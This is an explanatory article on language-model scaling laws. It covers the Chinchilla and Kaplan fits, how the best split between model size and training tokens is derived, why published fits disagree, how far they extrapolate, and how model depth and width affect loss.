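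Until 2022, developers put most of their extra compute into making models larger. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times as large for every tenfold increase in compute, trained on only 1.8 times as many tokens. The largest dense models grew from 175 billion to 530 billion parameters, while most still trained on about 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that these models should have been much smaller and trained on far more text.

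### Three ways to find the optimum

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 transformers with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Each run used less than one full pass through the dataset. They estimated the best split of compute between model size and data in three ways.

The first method uses whole training curves. The team trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters, with four runs per size, the longest 16 times as long as the shortest. The learning rate, which controls how far an update moves the weights, fell by a factor of ten over each run's planned length. Lowering it reduces the loss, so a long run stopped early has a higher loss than a shorter run that finishes its schedule at the same point. The team smoothed the loss curves and, at 1,500 levels of compute, noted which model had the lowest loss and how many tokens it had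 been trained on. They then fitted straight lines to these points on log-log axes and found that the best model size and number of tokens both grew as C^0.50.

For the second method, the team fixed nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs and trained models of many sizes at each one. The budget and the model size together determine the number of tokens. Plotting the final loss against the logarithm of model size gives a valley-shaped IsoFLOP curve for each budget. The team fitted a parabola to each curve, took its lowest point as the best size for that budget, and fitted a line through the nine lowest points. The best size grew as C^0.49 and the best number of tokens as C^0.51.

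Most of the models on an IsoFLOP curve are deliberately too large or too small for their compute budget. *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, from Marin, an open project that publishes its training runs, describes one such model with 6.7 billion parameters, trained on 7 billion tokens with 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The Chinchilla law, with the corrected constants given below, gives an optimum for that budget of about 1.5 billion parameters and 33 billion tokens. The larger model is useful only because it helps to locate the point on the curve where loss is lowest.

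Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that this second method has become the most popular, and they list Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft among its users. They also show that it can miss the optimum even with noise-free data. Unless α and β are equal, the valley is asymmetric, so the lowest point of the fitted parabola lies slightly to one side of the true minimum. With Chinchilla's exponents, the error is a few per cent if the models range from a sixteenth of the best size to 16 times it, and well under 1% if they range from half to double the best size. Keeping the range narrow and centred on the expected optimum therefore reduces the error.

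The third method fits the two-term formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, to the final losses of all the runs. It chooses the five constants that minimise the Huber loss between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses. Because the search can get stuck on a poor solution, it starts from many guesses (a later replication used 4,500) and keeps the best result. In the resulting fit, the best model size grows as C^0.46 and the best number of tokens as C^0.54. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula to 240 runs read off a published graph and found that the search behind these exponents had stopped too early.

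| Method | Best model size grows as | Best token count grows as | Ten times the compute means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | C^0.50 | C^0.50 | 3.2 × parameters, 3.2 × tokens |
| IsoFLOP curves | C^0.49 | C^0.51 | 3.1 × parameters, 3.2 × tokens |
| Two-term formula, as published | C^0.46 | C^0.54 | 2.9 × parameters, 3.5 × tokens |
| Two-term formula, refitted | C^0.51 | C^0.49 | 3.3 × parameters, 3.1 × tokens |

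Repeating the experiment now takes less compute. In 2022 each training length needed its own run, because the learning rate had to reach its low point at the end. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, instead held the learning rate constant in one long run and branched off a short decay at each token count they wanted to measure. They estimate that this roughly halved their compute. But the runs still need well-chosen settings. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted a law to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. They could see no law when they tried only four combinations of settings, such as learning rates, at each scale, and they needed 256 combinations to get an accurate one.

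### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Using the three methods, the team estimated that the best size for Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs was between 40 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team chose the top of that range and trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
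|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 74.5% | 77.4% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in four. It also predicted text better in every part of the Pile, a large collection of books, papers, code and web pages. Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on the Pile result because Chinchilla's training data, over four times as large as Gopher's, was more likely to include some of the test passages.

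The comparison between Chinchilla and Gopher was not perfectly controlled. Chinchilla used a newer optimiser (the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates), which by itself lowers the loss, and a slightly different tokeniser and data mix. By the 6ND rule, training it also took about 17% more compute, although the fitted law suggests that this would lower the loss by only about 0.004. The comparison also covered only these two models, with no sizes in between. Still, Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly everything at a quarter of the size, and it needed far less compute to run.

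### Deriving the best split

The two-term formula gives the optimum directly. Suppose a developer makes the model 1% larger. The budget is fixed, so the number of tokens falls by 1%. The parameter term, A/N^α, then shrinks by about α per cent of its value, and the data term, B/D^β, grows by about β per cent of its value. The change is worth making as long as the first effect is bigger than the second. At the optimum, they are equal:

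α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Replacing D with C/(6N) and solving for N gives the best size, and dividing C/6 by that size gives the best number of tokens:

N* = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D* = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

The exponent for model size has β in the numerator because a large β means that the data term shrinks quickly as tokens are added. A modest increase in data is then enough, and more of the extra compute can go into parameters.

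Putting N* and D* back into the formula shows how the loss falls when every budget is split in the best way. Both terms turn out to shrink at the same rate:

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the refitted constants, α is 0.3478 and β is 0.3658, so this exponent is 0.178. It is about half as large as α or β because the compute is split between parameters and data. Ten times the compute cuts the excess loss by a third, and halving the excess loss takes about 49 times the compute.

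If α and β are equal, N* and D* both grow as the square root of compute, so one fixed number of tokens per parameter works for every budget. If α and β differ, the best ratio, D*/N*, changes as C^((α−β)/(α+β)). For the refitted constants that exponent is only −0.025, so the ratio falls slowly, from about 22 tokens per parameter at 10²¹ FLOPs to 17 at 10²⁵.

### A budget of 10²⁴ FLOPs

Besiroglu and colleagues obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01 and B = 2,085.43. With these values, G is 0.12, and the best model for 10²⁴ FLOPs has 96 billion parameters and trains on 1.74 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter. The parameter term is 0.073 and the data term is 0.069, which gives a loss of 1.960.

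The next table shows the effect of spending the whole budget on a model of the wrong size. The last column gives the share of the compute that the developer could have saved by using the right split to reach the same loss.

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss | Compute wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 billion (4 times too small) | 6.95 trillion | 290 | 1.977 | 48% |
| 48 billion (2 times too small) | 3.48 trillion | 73 | 1.964 | 16% |
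| **96 billion** | **1.74 trillion** | **18** | **1.960** | **0** |
| 192 billion (2 times too large) | 0.87 trillion | 4.5 | 1.964 | 16% |
| 383 billion (4 times too large) | 0.43 trillion | 1.1 | 1.978 | 49% |

At a fixed compute budget, a model four times larger or smaller than the optimum has a loss only 0.018 higher, an increase of less than 1%. The two effects in the derivation cancel at the optimum, so a small error in model size barely raises the loss. The increase grows roughly with the square of the error on a log scale, so it is about four times as large for a model off by a factor of four as for one off by a factor of two.

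Whether this counts as flat depends on whether the difference is measured in loss or in compute. Loss falls so slowly with compute that a loss difference of 0.018 corresponds to about half the budget. That would matter to a developer spending hundreds of millions of dollars, but someone comparing two small models might not be able to tell it from random variation. Gopher was about four times too large for its budget. The fitted law predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU, though some of the improvement may have come from its new optimiser.

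Czech and colleagues compared the parabola method with a direct fit of the two-term formula, using the IsoFLOP measurements that Meta published for Llama 3. At the budget of Llama 3 405B, the parabola method gave about 60% too many tokens, which wasted 6.5% of the compute, or about $1.4 million at an assumed price of $2 per H100-hour. The error in tokens per parameter was larger. At a fixed budget, training on 1.6 times as many tokens means using a model 1.6 times smaller, so the recommended ratio was about 2.6 times too high. Meta trained the model on 38 tokens per parameter, and a direct fit would have given around 15.

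### How general is 20 tokens per parameter?

The rule of 20 comes from the first of DeepMind's three methods. Its projections range from 8 billion tokens for a model with 400 million parameters to 21.2 trillion for one with a trillion, always between 20 and 22 tokens per parameter. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, would have needed 3.7 trillion tokens, about 12 times as many as it was trained on.

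The derivation does not fix the best ratio at 20 tokens per parameter. When α equals β, the best ratio is (B/A)^(1/α), where A and B are constants for one dataset and one way of training. The ratio is very sensitive to these constants. With the refitted exponents, it is proportional to (B/A)^2.8. Lowering B by 10%, for instance by using text from which the model learns a little more per token, would lower the ratio by about a quarter, and halving B would divide it by about seven.

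Recent estimates vary about as much as this would suggest. The last column of the table compares the best model with one trained on the same budget at 20 tokens per parameter. Their sizes differ by only the square root of the factor by which their token-to-parameter ratios differ.

| Project | Best tokens per parameter | Best size, relative to the rule of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Marin's Delphi, at 10²³ FLOPs | 25 | 0.9 × |
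| nanochat | 10.5 | 1.4 × |
| Web text from DCLM and Nemotron-CC | 10–12 | 1.3–1.4 × |
| Diffusion language models, at 1.1 × 10²³ FLOPs | 80 | 0.5 × |
| Chemical language models | 80, falling to 3 | 0.5 ×, rising to 2.4 × |

The Delphi figure comes from the largest model in Marin's suite, which *About Delphi* lists at 25.0 billion parameters and 628 billion tokens. The card for a later maths version, *Delphi-25B-SimpleRL-Math*, calls this the compute-optimal point for 10²³ FLOPs. The refitted Chinchilla law gives 29 billion parameters for that budget, which is close even though Marin used different data, a different optimiser and a newer architecture.

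nanochat is a small open training program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Wang (2026) describes the experiment behind its ratio, an IsoFLOP sweep with four budgets and six model depths. In January, Karpathy had put the ratio at 8, according to Blockchain News' *nanochat miniseries v1*. Mintlify's *Scaling Laws*, a guide to the code, says the ratio is lower than Chinchilla's partly because smaller models benefit from more data per parameter. That would make it higher, so the guide's other reason, the different architecture, is more plausible.

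*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tested several ways of selecting documents from two large collections of web text. The best ratio was 10 to 12 training tokens per parameter for every selection method, and it showed no trend with compute. For the transformers in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, the best ratio fell as model size increased.

The two most distant estimates come from diffusion language models, which learn to restore hidden tokens throughout a passage instead of always predicting the next one. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) puts the optimum at 15 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens for the compute budget of LLaDA, an earlier diffusion model with 8 billion parameters and 2.3 trillion training tokens. The training objective can also move the optimum. In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Sahoo, Lemercier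 and colleagues (2026) simplified the loss function of one kind of diffusion model and found that the best models for a given budget became smaller.

*A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) shows how little the exact ratio of tokens to parameters can matter. The best model size grew from about 2.5 million parameters at 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs to about 700 million at 10¹⁹, which implies about 80 tokens per parameter at the smallest budget and between 3 and 4 at the largest. Yet using 20 throughout kept the loss within 1% of the optimum, because the models were never more than about 2.4 times too large or too small.

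Some differences between published ratios come only from how parameters and tokens are counted. In nanochat, the look-up tables that feed the attention layers hold about 55% of the parameters but need no FLOPs, and the ratio of 10.5 leaves them out. Including them would bring it below 5 for the same models. For DBRX, a mixture-of-experts model, Epoch AI's *Training tokens per parameter* lists 91 tokens per parameter when counting all parameters and 333 when counting only active ones. Tokens also vary in how much text they cover. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) varied this amount and found that, in most cases, the best number of bytes per parameter stayed the same. An optimum of 80 bytes per parameter, for example, would mean 20 tokens per parameter with a tokeniser that averages four bytes per token and 16 with one that averages five.

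Developers can use far higher ratios than any of these estimates. Llama 3 8B trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, because a small model takes less compute to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule of 20 only minimises training loss for a fixed training budget.

Data quality probably explains part of the variation. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a DeepSeek study in which better data lowered the best ratio, and the 10 to 12 tokens per parameter measured on modern filtered web text are consistent with this. But Delphi also trained largely on Nemotron-CC, one of the two collections used for those measurements, and its ratio is more than twice as high. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, using one ratio when the other was right would waste only about 6% of the compute.

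## Why published fits disagree and how far they extrapolate

Kaplan and colleagues and the Chinchilla team measured the same kind of model but gave developers conflicting advice on model size. The best model size grows with compute C as C^0.73 in the 2020 fit and as about C^0.50 in the 2022 fits. At one PF-day, well within the range of the 2020 experiments, the two laws roughly agree. Kaplan and colleagues' law gives 1.3 billion parameters and the refitted Chinchilla law gives 0.8 billion. At Gopher's compute budget, nearly 7,000 times larger, they give about 800 billion and 72 billion.

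Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.88, then lowered it to 0.73 because they knew their batches were too large for small models. Researchers have since traced nearly all of the remaining gap to choices that distort small experiments but hardly affect large ones.

### The learning-rate schedule

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule explained why their fit disagreed with the 2020 one. The standard schedule in the 2020 experiments lowered the learning rate over 131 billion tokens, even when the researchers measured the loss much earlier. At 5 billion tokens, the learning rate had barely begun to fall. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that such a mismatch raises the loss, but they did not show that it changes the exponent relating the best model size to compute. If the mismatch raises the loss of every run by a similar amount, the best size at each budget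 stays the same.

Porian and colleagues tested the idea in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced the 2020 result with 16 models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then removed the suspected errors one at a time. At these budgets the best run never used more than 10 billion tokens, by which point the old schedule had lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5%. Fully decaying the learning rate over the length of each run lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. Their final set-up reached 0.50 with a constant learning rate.

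So the schedule does not explain the conflict. In a real training run, though, decay does lower the loss, and the reduction is larger at larger budgets.

### The missing output layer

Kaplan and colleagues left the vocabulary matrix out of both N and C. Take a model with a width of 512, 8 layers and a vocabulary of 50,000:

- The layers have 12 × 8 × 512² = 25.2 million parameters.
- The output layer has 50,000 × 512 = 25.6 million.

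The output layer is as large as the rest of the network, so a count that leaves it out misses half of the FLOPs for matrix multiplication. In the largest GPT-2, such a count would miss about 5%.

The omission changes the exponent as well as the level because it is proportionally largest in small models. Suppose a developer adds 1% to the parameters in this model's layers by making it slightly wider and deeper. The output layer grows only with the width, so it gains a third of a per cent, and the whole model gains two thirds. In a very large model, the same step would add almost 1% to the total. Anyone who counts only the parameters in the layers therefore finds that adding 1% helps less in small models than in large ones, and concludes that the best model size rises steeply with compute.

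Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, calculated how big the effect should be. From Chinchilla's published dimensions they derived a formula for the total parameter count:

N_total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

Here N excludes embedding parameters. They put this formula into the refitted Chinchilla law, simulated training curves for 20 models ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, and analysed the curves with Kaplan and colleagues' definitions. The best model size appeared to grow as C^0.78, although the law that generated the data has an exponent of 0.51. With the original Chinchilla constants, the result was C^0.74. Neither is a true power law, because the local exponent peaks at around 2 million non-embedding parameters, where embeddings make up about three quarters of the model, and then falls towards 0.51.

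Pearce and Song also trained five tiny models, with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters and a context of only 16 tokens. They got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Both analyses used the same runs, so only the change in how they counted parameters can explain the difference.

In a third test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately distorted Chinchilla's parameter counts. Multiplying every N by the same constant hardly changed the fitted α, but α rose from 0.20 to 0.48 as they varied a constant added to every N from about −40 million to +40 million. The smallest Chinchilla model has about 42 million parameters, so these additions changed its count enormously and hardly affected that of the 16-billion-parameter model. Leaving embeddings out of the count distorts it in much the same way.

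### Warm-up and tuning

At the start of training, the learning rate climbs from near zero to its full value. Kaplan and colleagues made this warm-up last 3,000 updates, or 1.57 billion tokens, for every model. At the smallest compute budgets, the best run would have ended before the warm-up did, so small models needed extra tokens to get past it. At larger budgets the warm-up no longer mattered, so the best number of tokens rose slowly and it seemed best to use most of the extra compute for larger models. Porian and colleagues fixed this by giving each model as many warm-up tokens as it has parameters.

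The last problem was the batch size of about half a million tokens, which left the best small models with only a few hundred updates. The team searched for good batch sizes, learning rates and optimiser settings on small models, then extrapolated them to larger models. The table shows the effect of the corrections on one of their two datasets.

| Set-up | Best model size grows as | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
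|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 experiments | C^0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Output layer counted | C^0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Warm-up shortened as well | C^0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Decay matched to each run as well | C^0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Batch size and optimiser tuned, constant learning rate | C^0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The final fit also predicts a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's at the same compute budget. The team tuned its settings on runs of 20 tokens per parameter, which could have favoured that ratio. But the same settings gave 0.52 on a second dataset, and the team's analysis of its tuning runs suggests the bias is small.

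The two 2024 papers disagree about how much the parameter count explains. Pearce and Song attribute nearly the whole gap between 0.50 and 0.73 to it, while in the table it explains 0.13 of a total of 0.34. This is partly because the table starts from the raw exponent, which includes the batch-size problem. When Porian and colleagues kept their tuned settings but restored the other two errors, they got 0.72, almost exactly the corrected 2020 figure. The range of sizes probably matters too, because Pearce and Song's simulation included models thousands of times smaller than any in the other study, and the omission has the largest effect on small models.

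### The faulty fit in the Chinchilla paper

The Chinchilla paper also had an error. Its third method, the direct fit of the two-term formula, implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, while the other two methods implied about 20.

Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data from a scatter plot in the paper. They converted the PDF to SVG, a format that stores the position and colour of every point as text. Each point's position gave the run's model size and compute, and its colour gave the loss. The colour scale had only 256 shades, which limited the precision of the loss to about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs and dropped five that had very few tokens per parameter and unusually high losses.

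| Constant | Original fit | New fit | Standard error of new fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

DeepMind's original paper gave a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent relating the best model size to compute. Besiroglu and colleagues' 80% interval is about 50 times as wide. Because the width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, they would have needed about 2,500 times as many runs to match the original precision. That is 600,000 runs, while DeepMind probably had between 400 and 500.

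The Chinchilla team later confirmed the cause. Its program averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made the values so small that the search met its stopping rule before finding the best constants. The team had calculated the confidence interval by repeating the fit on resampled data. Those searches also stopped early, all close to where they started, which made the result look extremely precise. Rounding the published constants added a smaller error, since changing β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

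The mistake was easy to miss because both sets of constants predict a loss of 2.53 for a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. At the size and token count of Llama 3 405B, the original constants predict 1.81 and the new ones 1.89. The new fit's floor is above 1.81, so under the new law no model could reach that loss.

### What makes a fit fragile

Part of the problem is that B could plausibly be half or one and a half times its estimate, as the standard errors in the table show. The uncertainty is this large because a change in β can almost cancel the effect of a change in B over the measured range. A wider range of N and D makes such changes harder to cancel and reduces the effect of noise in the losses.

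The same near-ties also make the best fit hard to find. Czech and colleagues examined a five-constant fit to simulated data with no noise. The error was hundreds of billions of times more sensitive to some changes in the constants than to others, and least sensitive to changes in A and B. A search can therefore improve the exponents α and β but stop with A and B still wrong, and different starting points can lead to different answers. Once α and β are fixed, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so Czech and colleagues use a standard calculation to find the best values of those three exactly. The program then searches over only α and β, and the ratio of the greatest sensitivity to the least falls to about 11.

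How much an outlier affects a fit depends on the error function. Some of the five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues dropped had losses up to 70% above those of comparable models. If the fit minimizes squared errors on the logarithm of the loss, a run 70% too high counts as much as about 2,800 runs that miss by 1%, compared with about 55 with the Huber loss and threshold used for Chinchilla.

IsoFLOP fits have another source of error besides the asymmetry that shifts a fitted parabola. Researchers have to guess where each curve's minimum will be before they choose the model sizes to train. Czech and colleagues found that if the guess is off by the same factor at every budget, the fitted exponent is still correct and only the line's intercept is wrong. If the error grows with compute, the exponent is wrong too. They saw signs of both problems in the published curves for Chinchilla, Llama 3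 and DeepSeek. When they discarded the off-centre and nearly flat curves from the Llama 3 data, almost all of the 6.5% waste they had estimated for Llama 3 405B disappeared.

Outsiders often cannot check for any of this. Czech and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than 50 scaling-law papers, over half of which did not fully specify the search method, the error function or the starting points. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer concluded in their 2025 survey, *(Mis)Fitting*, that many published laws are hard to reproduce and that laws based on models of 100 million parameters or fewer are unreliable.

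Lourie and colleagues disagree with that last point and blame poor tuning, which hurts small models most. When they chose training settings at random, 7.9% came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Someone who tries only a few settings at each size will probably find a good one for the large models but miss it for the small ones, which tilts the curve. With thorough tuning, models of at most 34 million parameters were enough to fit an accurate scaling law.

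Lourie and colleagues also found that six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws, while decaying the learning rate cut the squared error of their loss predictions by 98%. The 2024 findings look like the reverse because those papers were about finding the best model size, and the learning-rate schedule can matter very little for that even when it matters a great deal for predicting loss.

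### The missing interaction between size and data

In the two-term formula, a given increase in data lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. Real models do not behave this way. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, measured how the loss changes across a grid of 404 runs and found that extra data helps more when the model is larger. They propose adding one constant, k:

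L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. When k is below 1, increasing model size and data together lowers the loss by more than the sum of the gains from increasing each alone. Kaplan and colleagues used a similar form in 2020, but with the exponents tied together.

Ajroldi and colleagues tested the new formula independently. They fitted both versions to models of 48 million to 983 million parameters and predicted the losses of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The typical error was 0.017 with the Chinchilla formula and 0.006 with the interaction, for which they estimated k at 0.41. The fits to the same runs also differ on how the best model size grows, which is as C^0.47 with the Chinchilla formula and C^0.42 with the interaction.

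For Videau and colleagues' data, the two formulas' recommended numbers of tokens per parameter diverge as compute grows, reaching a 100-fold difference at frontier compute. The version with the interaction follows the measured optimum more closely. This result weakens any allocation rule that relies on the two-term formula far outside its data, but it does not affect estimates read directly from IsoFLOP curves, which do not assume that formula.

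### How far the curves extrapolate

The further a fit is extrapolated, the more an error in its exponent distorts the forecast. If the exponent for the best model size is off by 0.05, a forecast for four orders of magnitude more compute than the data covers is off by a factor of 10^(0.05 × 4), or 1.6. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, that error wastes only about 7% of the compute, because loss changes slowly near the optimum. Over the same range, the gap of 0.23 between the 2020 and 2022 exponents changes the predicted size by a factor of 8, and a model that much too large would waste more than three quarters of the compute.

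The best-known successful forecast of loss is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the final losses of smaller models trained in the same way, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run. GPT-4's final loss, measured on OpenAI's own code, almost exactly matched the forecast.

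That is strong evidence that long extrapolations can work, but weaker evidence that they usually do, because it is a single forecast and OpenAI chose to publish it after it had succeeded. The task was also simpler than fitting loss as a function of both N and D, since OpenAI needed only one curve for one training recipe, with every model scaled up consistently.

Hold-out tests are more systematic. Researchers fit a law to low-compute runs and check it against high-compute ones. Videau and colleagues did this with two grids of runs, their own and an earlier one called Farseer. They fitted each law twice, once to all the lower-compute runs and once only to the edges of the grid, meaning the smallest models and the shortest runs. The table gives the average error for held-out runs beyond the fitted range in both model size and data.

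| Fitted to | Held-out runs | Chinchilla formula | With interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own grid, all cheaper runs | 3 | 5.2% | 0.7% |
| Own grid, edges only | 3 | 14.6% | 1.2% |
| Farseer, all cheaper runs | 7 | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| Farseer, edges only | 7 | 9.8% | 1.5% |

Because loss changes so slowly with compute, these small percentage errors in loss correspond to much larger differences in compute. The three held-out runs in the first grid used about 10²² FLOPs each, roughly ten times as much as the largest run in the fit. The refitted Chinchilla law gives a loss of 2.14 at that compute, so an error of 5.2% is 0.11, about the same as the improvement from a tenfold increase in compute. An error of 0.7% corresponds to about 30% more compute, which is accurate enough to be useful. The interaction helps most when the fit relies on unbalanced runs and hardly helps on the full Farseer grid.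 The exact figures deserve little weight because they come from only three and seven held-out runs.

Tuning also affects extrapolation. Porian and colleagues used their tuned law to choose the size and settings for a run with 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, about three times their largest fitted budget. The run's loss of 2.943 fell on the predicted trend. Curves fitted to their untuned experiments extrapolated poorly.

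When a fit extrapolates beyond about one order of magnitude, the floor becomes the main uncertainty. Ajroldi and colleagues fitted two formulas to the same runs and got floors of 1.42 and 1.03. Lourie and colleagues repeated their fit on independent samples of 128 runs each. The curves agreed near the data but separated farther out because each sample gave a different floor.

One study compared two transformer designs, one that normalises the vectors before each block and one that does so afterwards, and found that the forecast depended on the assumed loss floor. Normalising first gave the lower loss at the sizes trained. When the fit gave each design its own floor, the extrapolated curves crossed and normalising afterwards eventually gave the lower loss. When the fit assumed a shared floor, normalising first stayed ahead. Both versions of the fit used the same runs and were about equally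 accurate on the held-out models.

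## Does the shape of the model matter at equal compute?

The Chinchilla formula describes a model only by its parameter count, N, so it predicts the same loss for a model with 6 wide layers as for one with 48 narrower layers if both have the same number of parameters and training tokens. It also has no term for context length or for the parameters that a mixture-of-experts model stores but doesn't use for a given token.

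### Width against depth

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues trained models of similar size in different shapes. The usual measure of shape is the aspect ratio, the width divided by the number of layers. Changing it by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288, a ratio of 715, came within 3% of the loss of the GPT-2 shape, whose ratio is 33.

However, lowering the loss by 3% takes about 50% more parameters, or about 80% more compute, according to the fitted laws in the same paper.

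Levine, Wies and colleagues (2020), in *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention*, argued that a model's width limits how much depth it can use. They analysed a simplified transformer without softmax, normalisation or other non-linear functions, and calculated how complex a relationship between two groups of input tokens it could represent. Up to a depth proportional to the logarithm of the width, extra layers are so effective that a shallower network would need an enormous width to replace them. Beyond that depth, extra layers and extra width help about equally. In their experiments with real transformers of 6 to 48 layers, some models were also too deep for their size and did worse than shallower, wider ones. They extrapolated the pattern to the GPT-3 family and to a model with a trillion parameters:

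| Parameters | GPT-3 family, layers × width | Aspect ratio | Recommended layers × width | Aspect ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 12 × 768 | 64 | 23 × 555 | 24 |
| 1.3 billion | 24 × 2,048 | 85 | 42 × 1,550 | 37 |
| 175 billion | 96 × 12,288 | 128 | 80 × 13,500 | 169 |
| 1 trillion | – | – | 95 × 30,100 | 317 |

Shape can also affect task performance when it hardly affects pretraining loss. For *Scale Efficiently* (2021), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues pretrained more than 200 transformers and fine-tuned them on language tasks. Pretraining loss depended mostly on model size, as Kaplan and colleagues had found, but task scores did not. A 12-layer version of Google's T5-XXL predicted text better than a 32-layer version of T5-XL, yet scored between 1.4 and 3.4 points lower on three task measures. These models had separate components for reading input and writing output, so the result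 may not apply to decoder-only models that work from a prompt.

### Deep models need different settings

In most of their runs, Kaplan and colleagues set the learning rate from the parameter count alone, so deep and shallow models of the same size used the same rate. That may have put the deep models at a disadvantage. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, found that the best learning rate for a shallow model is often wrong for a deep one. Their method, CompleteP, divides the output of each attention and feed-forward block by a number proportional to the depth before adding it to the block's input. It also rescales the learning rates and other settings. Settings tuned on a two-layer model then work for models with more than a hundred layers.

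The paper compares CompleteP with µP, an earlier method that adjusts the settings only for width. The table shows the results for models with about 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

| | 32 layers, width 1,984 | 179 layers, width 832 | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect ratio | 62 | 4.6 | |
| Loss with µP | 2.302 | 2.386 | 3.6% |
| Loss with CompleteP | 2.286 | 2.330 | 1.9% |
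| Compute saved by CompleteP | 11.8% | 34.4% | |

So bad settings caused about half of the deep model's disadvantage. The best aspect ratio was the same under µP and CompleteP, but CompleteP made the loss less sensitive to it. Under CompleteP, models with a ratio as low as 11.8 stayed within 1% of the best loss, while under µP the ratio had to be at least 38.7. In these experiments, a 1% difference in loss was equivalent to about 16% of the compute.

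Fahim and Karim (2026) reached a much more drastic conclusion in *The Depth Delusion*, that GPT-3 and Llama 3 70B may be about four times too deep. In their largest comparison, a 32-layer model with 6.9 billion parameters had a loss of 2.298 and a 64-layer model with 6.4 billion had a loss of 2.417. But they trained each model only once and used the same peak learning rate for every shape, which is the problem CompleteP addresses. Their fit also could not establish that adding parameters helps, because the 95% interval for the exponent on parameter count ran from −0.21 to 0.65.

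### Separate terms for width and depth

A fitted law can include shape by replacing the parameter term with one term for width, d, and another for depth, ℓ:

L = E + a/d^p + b/ℓ^q + B/D^β

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, fitted this form to about 200 of the Chinchilla runs and found p = 0.98 and q = 1.2, with an average error of 0.4%. The depth exponent is less certain, with a standard error of 0.3.

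They also measured how much each layer changes a token's vector in existing models. Most middle layers made small changes, which shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers in the model. Changes in neighbouring layers were only weakly correlated. These results support Liu's explanation of depth scaling, that layers mostly average out one another's errors. Kaplan and colleagues had noted in 2020 that loss would be insensitive to depth if deep transformers behaved like collections of shallower ones.

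*Neural Scaling Universality* sets both exponents to 1 and derives the best shape. The number of parameters is proportional to ℓd², so making a model 1% wider at the same size means removing about 2% of its layers. The width term then falls by 1% and the depth term rises by 2%. At the optimum these changes cancel, so the width term must be twice the depth term:

a/d = 2b/ℓ, and therefore d/ℓ = a/2b

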